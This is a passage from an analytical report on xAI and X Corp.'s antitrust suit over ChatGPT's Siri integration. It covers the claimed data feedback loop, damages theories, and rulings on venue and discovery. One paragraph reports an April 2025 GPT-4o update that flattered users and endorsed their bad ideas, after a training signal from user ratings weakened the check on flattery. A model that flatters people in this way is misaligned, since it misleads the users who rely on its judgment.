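Even a small amount of foreclosure could do lasting damage if each lost prompt made a competitor's next model worse. This is the plaintiffs' data feedback loop, and it could work in at least three ways.

The best known is preference training. A developer takes a prompt that somebody really sent, has the model write several answers, and asks people to rank them. It then trains a second program, the reward model, to give each answer a score r that predicts the rankings. In the usual formula, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

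P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent, and a 2-point lead gives 88 percent. The developer then adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score higher. Real prompts help because they show what people want, including badly worded and odd requests that an engineer would not think of.

Prompts also help developers evaluate models. Developers collect questions on which a model fails and test each new version on them before release. Rare failures show up sooner in a chatbot with many users.

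The last of these uses is product testing, in which a developer gives two versions to different users and compares how they respond. Scale matters here because small differences take many ratings to detect. A common rule of thumb is that each version needs about 16 × p × (1 − p) / d² ratings, where p is the approval rate and d is the difference to be detected. If users approve of half the answers they rate, detecting a difference of one percentage point takes about 40,000 ratings per version, and detecting a tenth of a point takes about 4 million.

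If we also assume that users rate one answer in a hundred, ChatGPT could finish the larger test in under eight hours with its July 2025 traffic. A chatbot with 50 million prompts a day would need 16 days. Grok received roughly that many prompts a day in the summer of 2026, if each visit Graphite counted brought one prompt.

This illustration also supports the plaintiffs' best argument, which is that a seemingly trivial share of the market can matter to a small competitor. One percent of Siri's requests would be 15 million prompts a day, well under 1 percent of ChatGPT's traffic but 30 percent of Grok's. If Grok had received all of them, it could have finished the test in about 12 days instead of 16.

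Access to Siri would have helped xAI less if Apple had also offered other chatbots. If Siri's users had chosen among several and a tenth had picked Grok, Grok's traffic would have grown by 3 percent. Apple's privacy terms would probably have limited xAI to training on data from linked accounts, which would have reduced the benefit further.

### What limits the loop

Preference training needs surprisingly few prompts. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI developed the method it later based ChatGPT on. OpenAI trained the reward model on about 33,000 prompts, a number ChatGPT received in little more than a second in mid-2025. About 40 hired workers ranked answers and wrote sample ones. People preferred the resulting model to the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger.

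Zhou and colleagues (2023) went further in *LIMA*, where they took a model that had only learned to predict text and trained it on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, without any preference training. Human judges rated its answers as good as or better than those of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, in 43 percent of comparisons. They preferred GPT-4's answers in the rest, and developers now use far more data than either team did. But both results suggest that the quality of the examples matters more than having billions of them, and a company as rich as SpaceX can buy good examples.

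Some of the largest recent gains have not depended on users. DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming tasks. During that training, the model's success rate on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71 percent. Letters of condolence and holiday plans have no checkable answers, so user preferences keep more of their value for those tasks.

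A company can also train its model on the output of another company's stronger model, which is called distillation. Infobae reports that Apple developed its new models this way, using Gemini. That gave Apple some of the benefit of whatever Google had learned from its users.

User feedback can even make a chatbot worse. In April 2025 OpenAI, which had more user ratings than any competitor, released an update to GPT-4o that flattered people and endorsed their bad ideas. It withdrew the update within days. OpenAI explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check.

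In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) tested the value of ordinary conversations by training models on exchanges where users had corrected or complained about an answer. The training helped on short questions that researchers had written, but not on longer and more complicated ones. The results depended heavily on whether the user's original prompt was clear.

The strongest evidence for the loop comes from Cursor, the coding tool now called Grok Build. Its developers reported in September 2025 that its model for suggesting the next piece of code handled over 400 million requests a day. They retrained the model repeatedly on whether programmers accepted its suggestions, sometimes within hours of releasing the previous version. The new model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate.

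That loop is real, and its effect was large and quick, but the conditions were unusually good. A programmer accepts or ignores each suggestion within a second or two, so every request produces clear feedback, whereas most people read a chatbot's answer without commenting on it. xAI would have learned even less from Siri users, because someone who asks a phone one question and then puts it away leaves hardly any sign of whether the answer was good.

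### What economists have found

*Data-Enabled Learning, Network Effects, and Competitive Advantage* (2023), by Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright, models two companies that compete for customers and improve their products by learning from the customers they win. The size of the leader's advantage depends on how much data each company already has, what customers expect, and the shape of the learning curve. A competitor with much less data can offer nearly the same quality if the curve flattens early, but the leader may stay ahead if it keeps rising.

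Hagiu and Wright distinguish between learning across users, where one person's data improves the product for everybody, and learning within users, where it improves the product only for that person. The plaintiffs' loop is mainly about learning across users, but chatbots increasingly learn within users too. Since April 2025 ChatGPT has been able to draw on a person's earlier conversations, so someone who has used it for a year may find Grok worse at first because Grok has no history with them. An early lead on the iPhone could therefore be valuable even if additional users' data doesn't improve the product for everybody. This advantage would again apply only to people who linked an account.

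Most measurements of the advantage a company gains from user data come from search engines, where the subject has been debated for longer. Before she became OpenAI's expert, Tucker studied with Lesley Chiou what happened when Yahoo and Microsoft's Bing shortened the time they kept users' search records. In *Search Engines and Data Retention* (2017), they reported no clear fall in the accuracy of the results. The plaintiffs' lawyers can describe her as a sceptic of data advantages, but she reached that view years before OpenAI released a chatbot.

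*Complementarities in Learning from Data* (2023), by Maximilian Schaefer and Geza Sapi, is less favorable to OpenAI. It used records from Yahoo and found that results for a given search improved as more people made it, and improved faster when the search engine knew more about the individual users. The two studies can both be right, because old records may add little to a search engine that has plenty of new ones, while results for a rare search still improve with each additional person who makes it.

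In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment on why Google keeps its lead. When they made Google users choose a search engine, Bing's share rose by only 1.1 percentage points. They also paid some people to use Bing for two weeks, and a third of those who accepted then preferred to keep using it. In a model based on these results, giving Microsoft access to Google's data had only a small effect on market shares.

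This last study suggests that Musk's companies may have emphasised the wrong loss. Trying an unfamiliar product changed people's minds, while extra data improved the product relatively little. If chatbots work the same way, Grok lost more because Siri never mentioned it than because it missed out on training data. But people will not discover a chatbot through a feature they never turn on, and usage of the integration was low.

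Search is also an imperfect guide to chatbots. A search engine learns page by page which results people click, so it has little data for a search that nobody has made before. A language model can answer new questions because it learned general patterns from an enormous amount of text. That should make the loop weaker for chatbots, although no published study has measured it for ChatGPT or Grok.

### Has the loop protected ChatGPT?

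To support their argument about the loop, Musk's companies cite testimony by Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, and a post by FTC staff. Turley agreed under oath in the Google search case in April 2025 that user data makes ChatGPT better. His testimony is useful to Musk's companies because he works for OpenAI, which they are suing. But he also told that court that access to Google's search data would help OpenAI improve ChatGPT faster, so OpenAI stood to gain if the judge thought data was important.

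The FTC post *Generative AI Raises Competition Concerns* dates from June 2023, four months before xAI released Grok. The staff warned that network effects, in which a product becomes more valuable as more people use it, might tip the market towards one company, but nobody could yet have measured that risk.

OpenAI has made a similar claim in its own marketing. When it announced that it had 900 million users, it wrote that "as usage scales, the product improves in ways people feel immediately". The plaintiffs will surely want to show that sentence to a jury. OpenAI then listed improvements in speed, reliability, safety and consistency. Some of these owe more to larger data centres and better engineering than to learning from prompts, so the sentence supports an advantage of size more clearly than the loop.

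Events since 2025 fit a weak loop better than a strong one. Gemini, Claude and Grok all gained share during the period of the alleged exclusion. If the loop were strong, ChatGPT should have pulled further ahead, because it had several times as many prompts as anyone else. OpenAI makes this point in its motion, according to 凤凰网, and says Meta gained share too.

ChatGPT was close to a billion weekly users in July 2026, seven months later than OpenAI had hoped, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026). PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* reported that growth had slowed the previous autumn because of stronger competition and because many users disliked the GPT-5 model. OpenAI had used its prompts, the most of any company, to build that model.

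The plaintiffs can reply that these gains do not show what would have happened without the deal. Google could get many prompts from its own search engine and Android phones, and Anthropic from the programmers who use Claude, so neither depended on Siri. Grok might have grown even faster with access to the iPhone's software. All of this is possible, so the loop could exist but be too weak to outweigh the other factors.

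xAI is better placed than any outside economist to settle the question. It could train one version of Grok on all of its users' prompts and another on three quarters of them, then measure how much worse the second version is. An internal test of that kind would be much better evidence than a post from 2023 or a sentence from a press release. The documents that OpenAI said were missing in February 2026 included anything that would let it examine the claim that the deal deprived Grok of essential training data.

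## Did the deal harm Grok and X, and how would damages be measured?

Grok may have lost some users because of the deal, but no public evidence shows how many, and Grok grew quickly while ChatGPT was the only chatbot in Siri. X Corp.'s claim is weaker, because most of the harm it alleges resulted from harm to Grok. The companies ask for billions of dollars in their complaint without explaining how they arrived at that amount.

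### Which losses count

The Supreme Court set out the rule on antitrust injury in *Brunswick v. Pueblo Bowl-O-Mat* (1977). Brunswick, a bowling equipment maker, had taken over bowling centres that could not pay what they owed it. Competing centres sued, saying they would have earned more if Brunswick had let the failing ones close. The Court held that they could not recover those profits even if the takeovers were illegal, because their real complaint was that competition had continued.

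xAI is in a better position than the bowling centres. An exclusive deal harms competition by shutting rivals out, so a rival that loses business this way has normally suffered the right kind of injury. But xAI can recover only for the exclusion. Apple could lawfully have put ChatGPT in Siri under a non-exclusive deal, and Grok would have lost some users to it anyway. Suppose 1,000 people stopped using Grok because Siri offered them ChatGPT. If 800 of them would have picked ChatGPT even from a menu that included Grok, xAI's claim covers the other 200.

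OpenAI asked Pittman to dismiss the case in 2025, arguing that the plaintiffs had not shown the kind of injury antitrust law requires, Parameter reported. Apple called the claims "speculation on top of speculation", according to MacRumors.

### From Siri to Grok's revenue

Apple was mocking the number of steps in xAI's argument. xAI has to show that Apple would have let Grok into Siri without the OpenAI deal, and that a meaningful number of iPhone owners would then have used it. xAI also says that these users' prompts would have improved Grok, and that a better Grok would have earned more money.

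In *Zenith Radio v. Hazeltine Research* (1969), the Supreme Court said that a plaintiff need only prove that the violation was a material cause of its loss, and doesn't have to rule out every other cause. So xAI could win even if Grok's own problems contributed to its losses. It could not win if Apple would have kept Grok out of Siri even without the OpenAI deal, because the deal would then have made no difference to Grok.

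Part of the claim doesn't depend on the data feedback loop. Someone who discovered Grok through Siri might have subscribed even if their questions did nothing to improve the model. OpenAI hoped the integration would bring ChatGPT subscribers in this way, and says it didn't. If the most famous chatbot in the world gained few subscribers from Siri, Grok seems unlikely to have gained many.

Musk's companies can respond that most iPhone owners had already heard of ChatGPT by December 2024, so they learned little when Siri mentioned it, but many had never tried Grok and might have liked it.

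### X Corp.'s separate claim

X Corp. offers Grok in the X app, where people use it to ask questions and look into posts, but does not make a chatbot itself. X Corp. says the deal made Grok weaker than it would otherwise have been. A weaker Grok would make X less appealing to users, and therefore to subscribers and advertisers.

Customers can often sue over a monopoly, because they pay its prices or put up with its quality. X Corp. has a harder case because it is a customer of the alleged victim, xAI, which supplies its chatbot. OpenAI did nothing to X Corp. directly. In *Associated General Contractors v. California State Council of Carpenters* (1983), the Supreme Court told judges to consider how direct an injury is, how speculative the damages are, and whether two plaintiffs might collect for the same loss. A union had complained that an employers' association pushed building work towards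 non-union firms, and the Court found the union's own losses too indirect.

All three considerations count against X Corp. Its loss depends on every step of xAI's argument and also on the claim that users would have valued X more with a better Grok in it. There is also a real risk of paying twice for the same loss, because SpaceX owns both plaintiffs and extra subscriptions that a better Grok brought to X could easily appear in both companies' calculations.

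X Corp.'s best reply is that Apple meant to hurt it. Under the super-app theory, Apple sought to weaken Grok to keep X from threatening the iPhone, and the Supreme Court held in *Blue Shield of Virginia v. McCready* (1982) that an injury "inextricably intertwined" with the harm the defendants intended can support a claim. That argument was stronger while Apple was in the case. OpenAI doesn't sell phones, so the plaintiffs would have to prove that it joined a plan to protect the iPhone.

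### The App Store allegations

Musk's companies also blame the App Store for some of their losses. Belanger reported that Apple's editors often included ChatGPT in their "Must-Have Apps" list but never included Grok. In the weeks before the suit, Grok ranked second in the Productivity category and X ranked first in News, according to International Business Times' *Elon Musk's X Corp and xAI Drop Grok Monopoly Lawsuit Against Apple* (2026). The plaintiffs say Grok's omission from the list shows favouritism. They also say Apple lowered Grok in search results and was slow to approve its updates.

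Apple denied rigging anything. It said the list gives its editors' recommendations and would have little point if it only repeated the download charts. That is a good defense of the list, but it doesn't address the alleged delays to updates. A log of submission and approval dates could quickly confirm or refute those delays.

The rankings also pose a problem for the plaintiffs. They show that Grok was popular enough to deserve a recommendation, but because it ranked second in its category, users were clearly finding it. When Musk claimed that Apple made it impossible for any OpenAI competitor to reach the top of the chart, X users replied that DeepSeek had done so that same year (SiliconANGLE, *Elon Musk’s xAI sues Apple and OpenAI over alleged anticompetitive practices*, 2025).

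Now that Apple is no longer a defendant, these allegations could hurt the plaintiffs' case more than they help it. Apple runs the App Store, so if its editors ignored Grok for their own reasons, OpenAI owes nothing for the downloads Grok lost as a result. The plaintiffs' expert would have to separate those losses from the ones the deal caused. The plaintiffs could avoid this by proving that OpenAI and Apple also agreed on Grok's treatment in the App Store, but no evidence of that is public.

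Failing to separate losses by cause can cost a plaintiff most of its damages. In 1980 a jury awarded the telephone company MCI $600 million against AT&T, before trebling. The federal appeals court in Chicago threw out the amount in 1983 because MCI's estimate did not distinguish losses caused by AT&T's illegal acts from those caused by its legal ones. A second jury awarded $37.8 million. The Supreme Court applied similar reasoning in *Comcast v. Behrend* (2013), rejecting a damages model that measured the combined effect of four alleged wrongs when only one was still in the case.

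### What SpaceX told investors

OpenAI argues that SpaceX's offering documents are "diametrically opposed" to the harm that Musk's companies allege in Texas. Before selling shares to the American public, a company must file a registration statement describing its business and risks. Investors can sue if the statement misleads them on something important, so companies have good reason to be careful.

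SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 3 June, gives a favorable account of Grok. The number of people using its features each month rose from about 89 million at the end of 2025 to 117 million three months later, an increase of 31 percent. SpaceX told investors that subscriber growth had been strong and that Grok had reached leading scores on a difficult science test within two years of its first release, sooner than other developers had reported for their own models.

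The filing describes Grok's distribution as a strength. It calls X a "distribution and data engine" for SpaceX's AI business and shows investors how prominently Grok appears in the app. Grok also has access to around 350 million posts a day, which SpaceX presents as an advantage over its competitors.

SpaceX's account of why AI companies succeed may hurt the plaintiffs more than the growth figures do. In its filing, SpaceX says that leadership in AI will depend on how fast a company can add computing power. It also describes a self-reinforcing loop that starts with cheap computing, which leads to better models, which attract more users. In the Texas suit, however, the same company says that Grok fell behind because it lacked prompts.

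Other passages help the plaintiffs. SpaceX warns that competitors may "secure more favorable supplier or distribution arrangements" and form alliances with one another, and that some have greater access to data. It also admits that it has few AI customers compared with some rivals. These passages describe the danger that Musk's companies complain about, but nearly every technology company publishes similar warnings. None of them shows how much Grok lost.

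Koenig's report on the plaintiffs' October brief mentions their arguments about exclusivity and foreclosure but no reply to this point. The obvious reply is that the deal could have harmed Grok even as it grew. If Grok would have had 150 million users without the deal, for example, then the 117 million SpaceX reported would reflect a loss of 33 million.

That reply is correct, so the growth figures alone should not win the case for OpenAI. But the plaintiffs still have to prove the 150 million, or whatever their number is, and the reply doesn't explain why SpaceX gave investors a different account of what holds an AI company back.

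### Other explanations for Grok's small share

The complaint says that Grok had only a few percent of the market despite being the better product. If so, something other than quality kept its share low, and the plaintiffs want the jury to conclude that it was the deal.

Grok's late start offers a simpler explanation for why it trails ChatGPT. xAI released the first Grok model in November 2023, a year after ChatGPT, and for most of the next year only paying X subscribers could use the chatbot. It became free to everyone on X in December 2024, days before Apple added ChatGPT to Siri. By then hundreds of millions of people regularly used ChatGPT.

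Grok's reputation also puts some people off. In July 2025, weeks before the suit, it posted antisemitic messages on X, and xAI apologised. Around the start of 2026 it produced sexualised pictures of real women and sometimes of minors, about 3 million by one group's estimate, according to The Star's *Exclusive-SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026). Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors that Grok had made. US lawmakers demanded that Apple and Google remove Grok and X from their app stores. SpaceX warned investors that it might lose access to some markets because of the official inquiries. *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* reports that the company also listed Grok's "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes as a risk to its reputation.

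OpenAI can use the scandal to argue about Apple as well as users, since Apple advertises privacy and safety and might well have refused to let Siri pass questions to Grok in 2026. But the scandal cannot explain what Apple did in 2024. It also did not obviously drive people away, because Grok's share of US app users stayed far above its level of a year earlier, and some of those users may have come for the pictures.

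SpaceX's user figures give some evidence of how much a prominent position is worth. X and Grok together had about 550 million monthly users in March 2026, of whom 117 million, or 21 percent, used Grok's features. The proportion among X users must have been lower, because the 117 million includes people who use only the separate Grok app or website. So roughly four in five people who had Grok in front of them did not use it that month. The plaintiffs could reasonably answer that one in five is still a lot of people when the audience is so large, and that the iPhone's audience is larger. But X shows the Grok button by default, whereas iPhone users have to turn on the ChatGPT extension.

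Time (2026) judged that Musk's trial against OpenAI in Oakland mostly showed xAI's weaknesses. OpenAI will probably want the Fort Worth jury to hear about them too.

### Estimating the loss

Damages are the difference between what the plaintiffs earned and what they would have earned without the unlawful conduct. For each year, an expert would estimate

lost profit = (extra users × revenue per user) − cost of serving the extra users

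and add up the years, reducing future amounts because money later is worth less than money now. The courts are fairly forgiving about precision. In *Bigelow v. RKO Radio Pictures* (1946), the Supreme Court allowed juries to make a reasonable estimate once a plaintiff has proved that it was harmed, on the theory that a wrongdoer should not profit from the uncertainty it created. They may not guess.

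A damages estimate depends most on what it assumes would have happened without the deal. Apple might have integrated Grok alone, several chatbots, or none. If the deal was unlawful because it was exclusive, the natural comparison is an iPhone that offers ChatGPT and a few other chatbots. Grok would then have shared the traffic with Gemini and Claude as well as ChatGPT, and the expert has to estimate Grok's share.

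#### Finding a comparison

One way to estimate the extra users is to compare the plaintiff's business before and after the violation. That hardly works here because Grok's iPhone app came out in the United States only after ChatGPT had appeared in Siri.

The other usual method is to compare the plaintiff with a similar business that the violation did not affect, called a yardstick. The Fifth Circuit is strict about similarity. In *Eleven Line v. North Texas State Soccer Association* (2000), it threw out a verdict for the owner of an indoor soccer arena because he had not shown that his comparison businesses were enough like his own. Gemini and Claude would be poor yardsticks for Grok under that standard because Google has Android and Anthropic sells mainly to businesses.

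A better approach might be to compare how Grok did on different phones. The ChatGPT integration works on the iPhone 15 Pro but not on the ordinary iPhone 15. If the deal took users from Grok, Grok should have done worse among iPhone 15 Pro owners than among similar iPhone 15 owners. An expert made a similar comparison in *Conwood v. United States Tobacco* (2002), where Conwood, a snuff maker, complained that its dominant rival had removed Conwood's display racks from shops. He compared Conwood's growth in states where it had been strong beforehand with its growth where it had been weak. The jury's award was $1.05 billion after trebling, and the federal appeals court in Cincinnati upheld it.

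However, the test would miss part of xAI's claim. If a lack of prompts made Grok a worse chatbot, it was worse on every phone, so comparing one phone with another would not reveal that harm.

#### Lost subscriptions

Public figures allow a rough check on the word "billions". Chowdhry's *SpaceX* reports that subscriptions to Grok and X brought in about $365 million in 2025, and that about 1.9 million people were paying. That revenue is about $4.10 for each of the 89 million people using Grok at the end of that year.

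At that rate, 10 million extra users would have brought in about $93 million between the launch of the integration and the trial date, a little over two and a quarter years. To lose $1 billion in subscriptions, Grok would have needed to miss out on around 108 million users for the whole period, more than it had at the end of 2025. Trebling the damages reduces the number of lost users needed for a given award, but an award of several billion dollars would still require an enormous number.

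The calculation is crude. It overstates revenue per user by including X subscriptions that have nothing to do with Grok, and understates it by leaving out advertising and sales to businesses. iPhone owners may also be more willing to pay than the average user.

It also leaves out costs. SpaceX's AI business, which includes X, lost $6.4 billion from operations in 2025 on revenue of $3.2 billion. A company that loses money can still claim damages if the violation made its losses bigger. But most people use chatbots for free, and each answer costs the developer money. Apple reportedly pays OpenAI nothing. If it had paid xAI nothing too, answering Siri's questions might have increased xAI's losses at first.

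#### Lost company value

The plaintiffs could reach billions of dollars in damages much more easily by claiming that the Apple deal reduced xAI's value. When xAI bought X in March 2025, the transaction valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion, Parameter reported. If the Apple deal had lowered xAI's value by 1 percent, the loss would be about $800 million.

An investor values a young company on the profits it might make many years ahead, so this method suits xAI better than counting subscriptions. But assuming slightly faster growth or a slightly lower discount rate can change the result by billions. The expert also could not simply add lost future profits to the lost value, because the value already consists of those profits.

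The company's past valuations don't suggest an obvious loss. SpaceX reportedly valued the combined xAI and X at $250 billion in February 2026, more than double the total from eleven months earlier. Neither figure is a true market price, though, because Musk controlled the companies on both sides of each transaction. Other events would also have affected the value. SOC Investment Group, a shareholder group, argued that the departure of xAI's co-founders after the SpaceX deal should have prompted a reassessment of xAI's assets, according to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX IPO Paperwork Draws Disclosure Scrutiny* (2026). An expert would have to exclude the effect of those departures from any damages claimed from OpenAI.

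No damages estimate from either side's experts is public, and neither is a ruling on whether the jury may hear one. Any estimate needs a figure for the users or prompts that Grok lost. OpenAI says the plaintiffs' experts never calculated foreclosure. If that is true, the figure will be hard to defend.

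## How did the case survive dismissal, and what evidence did the sides obtain?

In November 2025, Judge Pittman denied the motions to dismiss and put off deciding whether the claims were sound until summary judgment, when both sides would have gathered evidence. Over the following months, Musk's companies won access to the files of Apple's head of software and to Apple documents about exclusivity, and OpenAI won access to Musk's emails at Tesla and SpaceX. Very little of what either side found is public.

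### Why the case stayed in Fort Worth

On 1 October 2025 Pittman asked the parties to explain what the dispute had to do with Fort Worth, and gave Apple and OpenAI until 9 October to request a transfer. Musk's companies urged him to keep the case and stressed how quickly his court worked, according to Law360's *X Corp. et al v. Apple Inc. et al*. OpenAI argued that the case belonged in northern California, where Musk's other lawsuits against it were pending. Apple also saw no factual link to Fort Worth, but thought a transfer would be inappropriate at that stage. Neither company filed a motion to transfer, which Pittman counted as a reason to keep the case.

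On 16 October Pittman, with evident reluctance, kept the case in the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas. He found "at best minimal connections" to Fort Worth. He thought one of the plaintiffs' strongest points was that Apple sells iPhones there and OpenAI offers ChatGPT nationwide, which would justify suing in any federal court in the country. He repeated a line from an earlier ruling, that venue "is not a continental breakfast" from which plaintiffs may pick at whim. But a 2024 Fifth Circuit decision had made transfers much harder, and he saw no way to avoid applying it. He then encouraged the companies to move their headquarters to Fort Worth and linked in a footnote to the city's page for businesses.

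OpenAI had to prepare its defence quickly in Fort Worth. On the day of the venue ruling, Pittman scheduled the trial for the four weeks beginning 19 October 2026, less than 14 months after the complaint, as MLex's *X Corp. suit against Apple over anticompetitive agreements* (2025) reported. He later moved the trial to March 2027.

### What the denial of dismissal means

In October, the plaintiffs answered the motions to dismiss by saying that Apple and OpenAI were trying to preserve their monopolies. Pittman rejected both motions in full on 13 November. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Apple Lose Bid to Toss Musk xAI Suit Over Competition* (2025) reported that he did not explain his decision but told the parties to submit further filings arguing their positions.

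A judge who denies a motion to dismiss has usually concluded that the complaint describes a plausible violation. The Supreme Court set that standard in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), an antitrust case against telephone companies, partly because discovery in antitrust cases is so expensive that a defendant with a good defence may settle just to avoid it. Pittman did not apply the standard in writing. His order therefore doesn't show whether he found it plausible that chatbots are a market of their own, or that lost prompts held Grok back, and neither side can cite it on those points.

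The denial suggests, at most, that the judge saw no flaw obvious enough to end the whole case on the pleadings. It may not show even that, since he may have preferred to rule once, after seeing the evidence. He had good reason to wait on exclusivity, because the defendants mainly argued that the complaint misdescribed the contract, and he could not yet test that.

Pittman could have decided other objections without evidence. For example, he could have considered whether X Corp.'s injury was too indirect from the complaint alone. The Fifth Circuit disposed of the Shreveport hospital case at that stage. Pittman instead let every claim proceed, including the weakest ones, so his ruling reflects how he wanted to manage the case more than the strength of the claims.

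The denial did OpenAI no lasting legal harm, because it can raise the same arguments again in its motion for summary judgment. Law360 reasonably read the order as a suggestion that the suit might best end without a jury trial, though Pittman did not indicate who would win. In practice, the denial helped the plaintiffs, who could now demand documents from two companies they compete with. OpenAI could also demand documents from the plaintiffs.

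### OpenAI's source code

Pittman referred many of the disputes over evidence to Hal Ray, a magistrate judge whose rulings Pittman, as the district judge, could overturn. Ray decided his first big dispute in January 2026, when the case was less than five months old and already had more than 135 docket entries. Throughout, he required that the material be relevant to a claim or defence and that its likely benefit justify the cost and burden of producing it.

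Early in the case, the two sides disagreed over a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI wanted to remain free to ask Musk for the same documents in his other lawsuits that he produced in Texas. If he refused, it wanted to be able to tell the judges in those cases confidentially which documents it meant, according to MLex's *OpenAI opposes X Corp.'s motion to compel in US antitrust litigation* (2025). In late December the parties agreed to take any dispute over using the Texas evidence in California to a federal judge in Texas.

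On 5 January 2026 Musk's companies asked the court to make OpenAI hand over its source code. 9to5Mac reported that OpenAI had argued it was technically impossible for Apple to integrate Grok, so Apple's deal with OpenAI did not keep Grok out. The plaintiffs said they needed the code to rebut this argument and to find out whether an iPhone could offer chatbots from several companies.

OpenAI replied that it had already produced the technical documents for the relevant APIs, the interfaces through which other companies' software communicates with OpenAI's. It also offered to agree either that neither side would use source code as evidence, or that OpenAI would give up any argument about technical infeasibility that related to the code. The plaintiffs did not accept either offer.

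The US District Court for the Northern District of Texas refused the request on 22 January. Ray wrote that Musk's companies were making a competitor choose between handing over its most sensitive information and admitting that Grok could have been integrated. He found the code irrelevant to whether Apple had unlawfully excluded Grok. He would have refused even if it had been relevant, because a company that wants a rival's secrets must first try less sensitive sources, and the plaintiffs had not.

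The refusal probably did the plaintiffs little harm. Whether an iPhone can pass a question to Grok depends mainly on Apple's software and on Grok's interface, which xAI built. OpenAI's code would mostly show what happens after a question reaches ChatGPT. Turning down the second agreement may have hurt the plaintiffs more, because it would have weakened a defence they were worried about. Since they rejected it, the offer may not bind OpenAI at trial, although it would make a technical defence awkward to present.

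Musk's companies also asked for the files of Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's work on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) before leaving for Anthropic in 2024. OpenAI called the request a fishing expedition. The court denied it in early February because Leike had played no part in the Apple project, as 9to5Mac's *xAI accused of destroying evidence in antitrust case against Apple and OpenAI* reported.

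### The disappearing messages

On 2 February 2026 OpenAI accused xAI of systematically destroying evidence. It relied on a sworn statement by xAI's former chief financial officer, who worked there from April to July 2025 and has since joined OpenAI. He said xAI's senior leaders discussed business almost entirely on Signal, an app whose messages can delete themselves, until Musk began directing staff to use X's own XChat. He said he and Musk used only those two apps to discuss business, including xAI's finances, its strategy and Grok's performance against ChatGPT and other rivals, and that Musk set the messages to vanish within a week. He also said executives made more sensitive information disappear sooner. He did not recall anyone at xAI telling him to keep documents for the lawsuit it already had against OpenAI.

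The deleted messages could have shown what xAI's managers thought was holding Grok back, at a time when they did not yet have to explain it to a court. Complaints about the iPhone would have helped xAI's own case, but if the managers mostly discussed computing power or ChatGPT's popularity, OpenAI has lost some of its best evidence.

A company must preserve evidence once it expects, or should expect, a lawsuit. OpenAI dates this duty to 10 June 2024, the day Musk attacked the deal on X. That date is debatable, because his post threatened a ban on Apple devices, not a lawsuit. The former executive's months at xAI are stronger grounds for the duty, because he left on 25 July 2025, a month before the complaint, and a suit of this size takes time to prepare. xAI also had to keep messages relevant to the earlier case in California.

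The possible penalties depend on intent. If xAI carelessly let messages disappear and this harmed OpenAI, the judge can only order measures to repair the harm. If xAI deleted them to keep an opponent from using them, he may tell jurors to assume that the contents were unfavourable to xAI, or dismiss the case.

OpenAI asked the court to treat the plaintiffs as having admitted that their staff used such messages for relevant business. It also asked the court to order the plaintiffs to stop using them or else preserve everything, and to certify that they had complied. It sought a neutral forensic inspector to investigate what was gone, and a special master, a court-appointed outside official, to settle disputes over that investigation. OpenAI did not ask for dismissal straight away, but penalties could follow once the inspector had reported.

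Musk's companies first refused to answer OpenAI's question about the messages, calling it irrelevant, then answered with a denial on 31 December 2025. That denial is their only known reply to the substance of the accusation. 9to5Mac reported in early February that neither company had commented publicly and that the court had not yet ruled. No later ruling on the forensic inspector is known.

One side supplied the evidence, and its witness now works for that side. He partly inferred why Musk chose those settings, but he swore to specific facts that Musk or other executives could contradict under oath. Two courts had also already criticised how Musk's side handled messages. In 2022 a Delaware judge in Twitter's suit against Musk found it likely that people on Musk's side had let relevant Signal messages auto-delete. In September 2025 the federal court in California wrote that something had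 "likely gone significantly wrong" with Musk's text messages in the dispute over OpenAI's nonprofit origins. Both findings make an innocent explanation harder to accept without an inquiry, though neither proves that xAI destroyed evidence about the iPhone deal.

### Musk's emails at Tesla and SpaceX

OpenAI also sought messages that still existed. In a motion of 3 April 2026, it asked for communications with investors, documents on xAI's valuation and projections, and the contents of Musk's email and messaging accounts, according to MLex's *OpenAI asks US judge to make X Corp., X.AI to produce documents* (2026). The investor material could show how xAI described Grok's prospects when it was raising money. By the hearing on 13 May, only the dispute over Musk's accounts remained.

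X Corp. and xAI argued that they did not control Musk's email accounts at Tesla and SpaceX. Judge Ray of the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas rejected this on the day of the hearing. He held that a company controls an account if its executive uses that account for the company's business, and noted that a California court had already found that Musk controlled both accounts. He ordered the plaintiffs to produce the relevant emails by 3 June. They told him they were still working through Musk's XChat and text messages, and he gave them the same deadline for those.

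The plaintiffs asked Pittman to overrule him, arguing that Musk was not a plaintiff and that OpenAI should get the emails from Tesla and SpaceX, which it had already subpoenaed (MLex's *X Corp. defends objection to producing Musk messages in US antitrust suit* (2026)). OpenAI complained that the plaintiffs were more than two months past the deadline to produce most of their documents. It said they had produced ten emails that Musk wrote, two of his text exchanges, and nothing from his Signal or XChat accounts (MLex's *OpenAI says US judge should reject X's objection to producing Musk messages* (2026)).

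Pittman sided with OpenAI on 2 June and refused to suspend the order. He based his decision on evidence that xAI's finance chief had sent company updates to Musk's SpaceX address, and he considered that evidence sufficient by itself, according to 9to5Mac's *Court orders Elon Musk to turn over Tesla and SpaceX emails*. He set no new deadline.

A subpoena is the usual way to get documents from a company outside the case, so the plaintiffs had a reasonable technical point. But Musk runs Tesla, SpaceX and xAI, and SpaceX had owned xAI since February. A subpoena would also have let Tesla and SpaceX raise their own objections, and discovery was due to end on 31 July.

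### What Apple had to hand over

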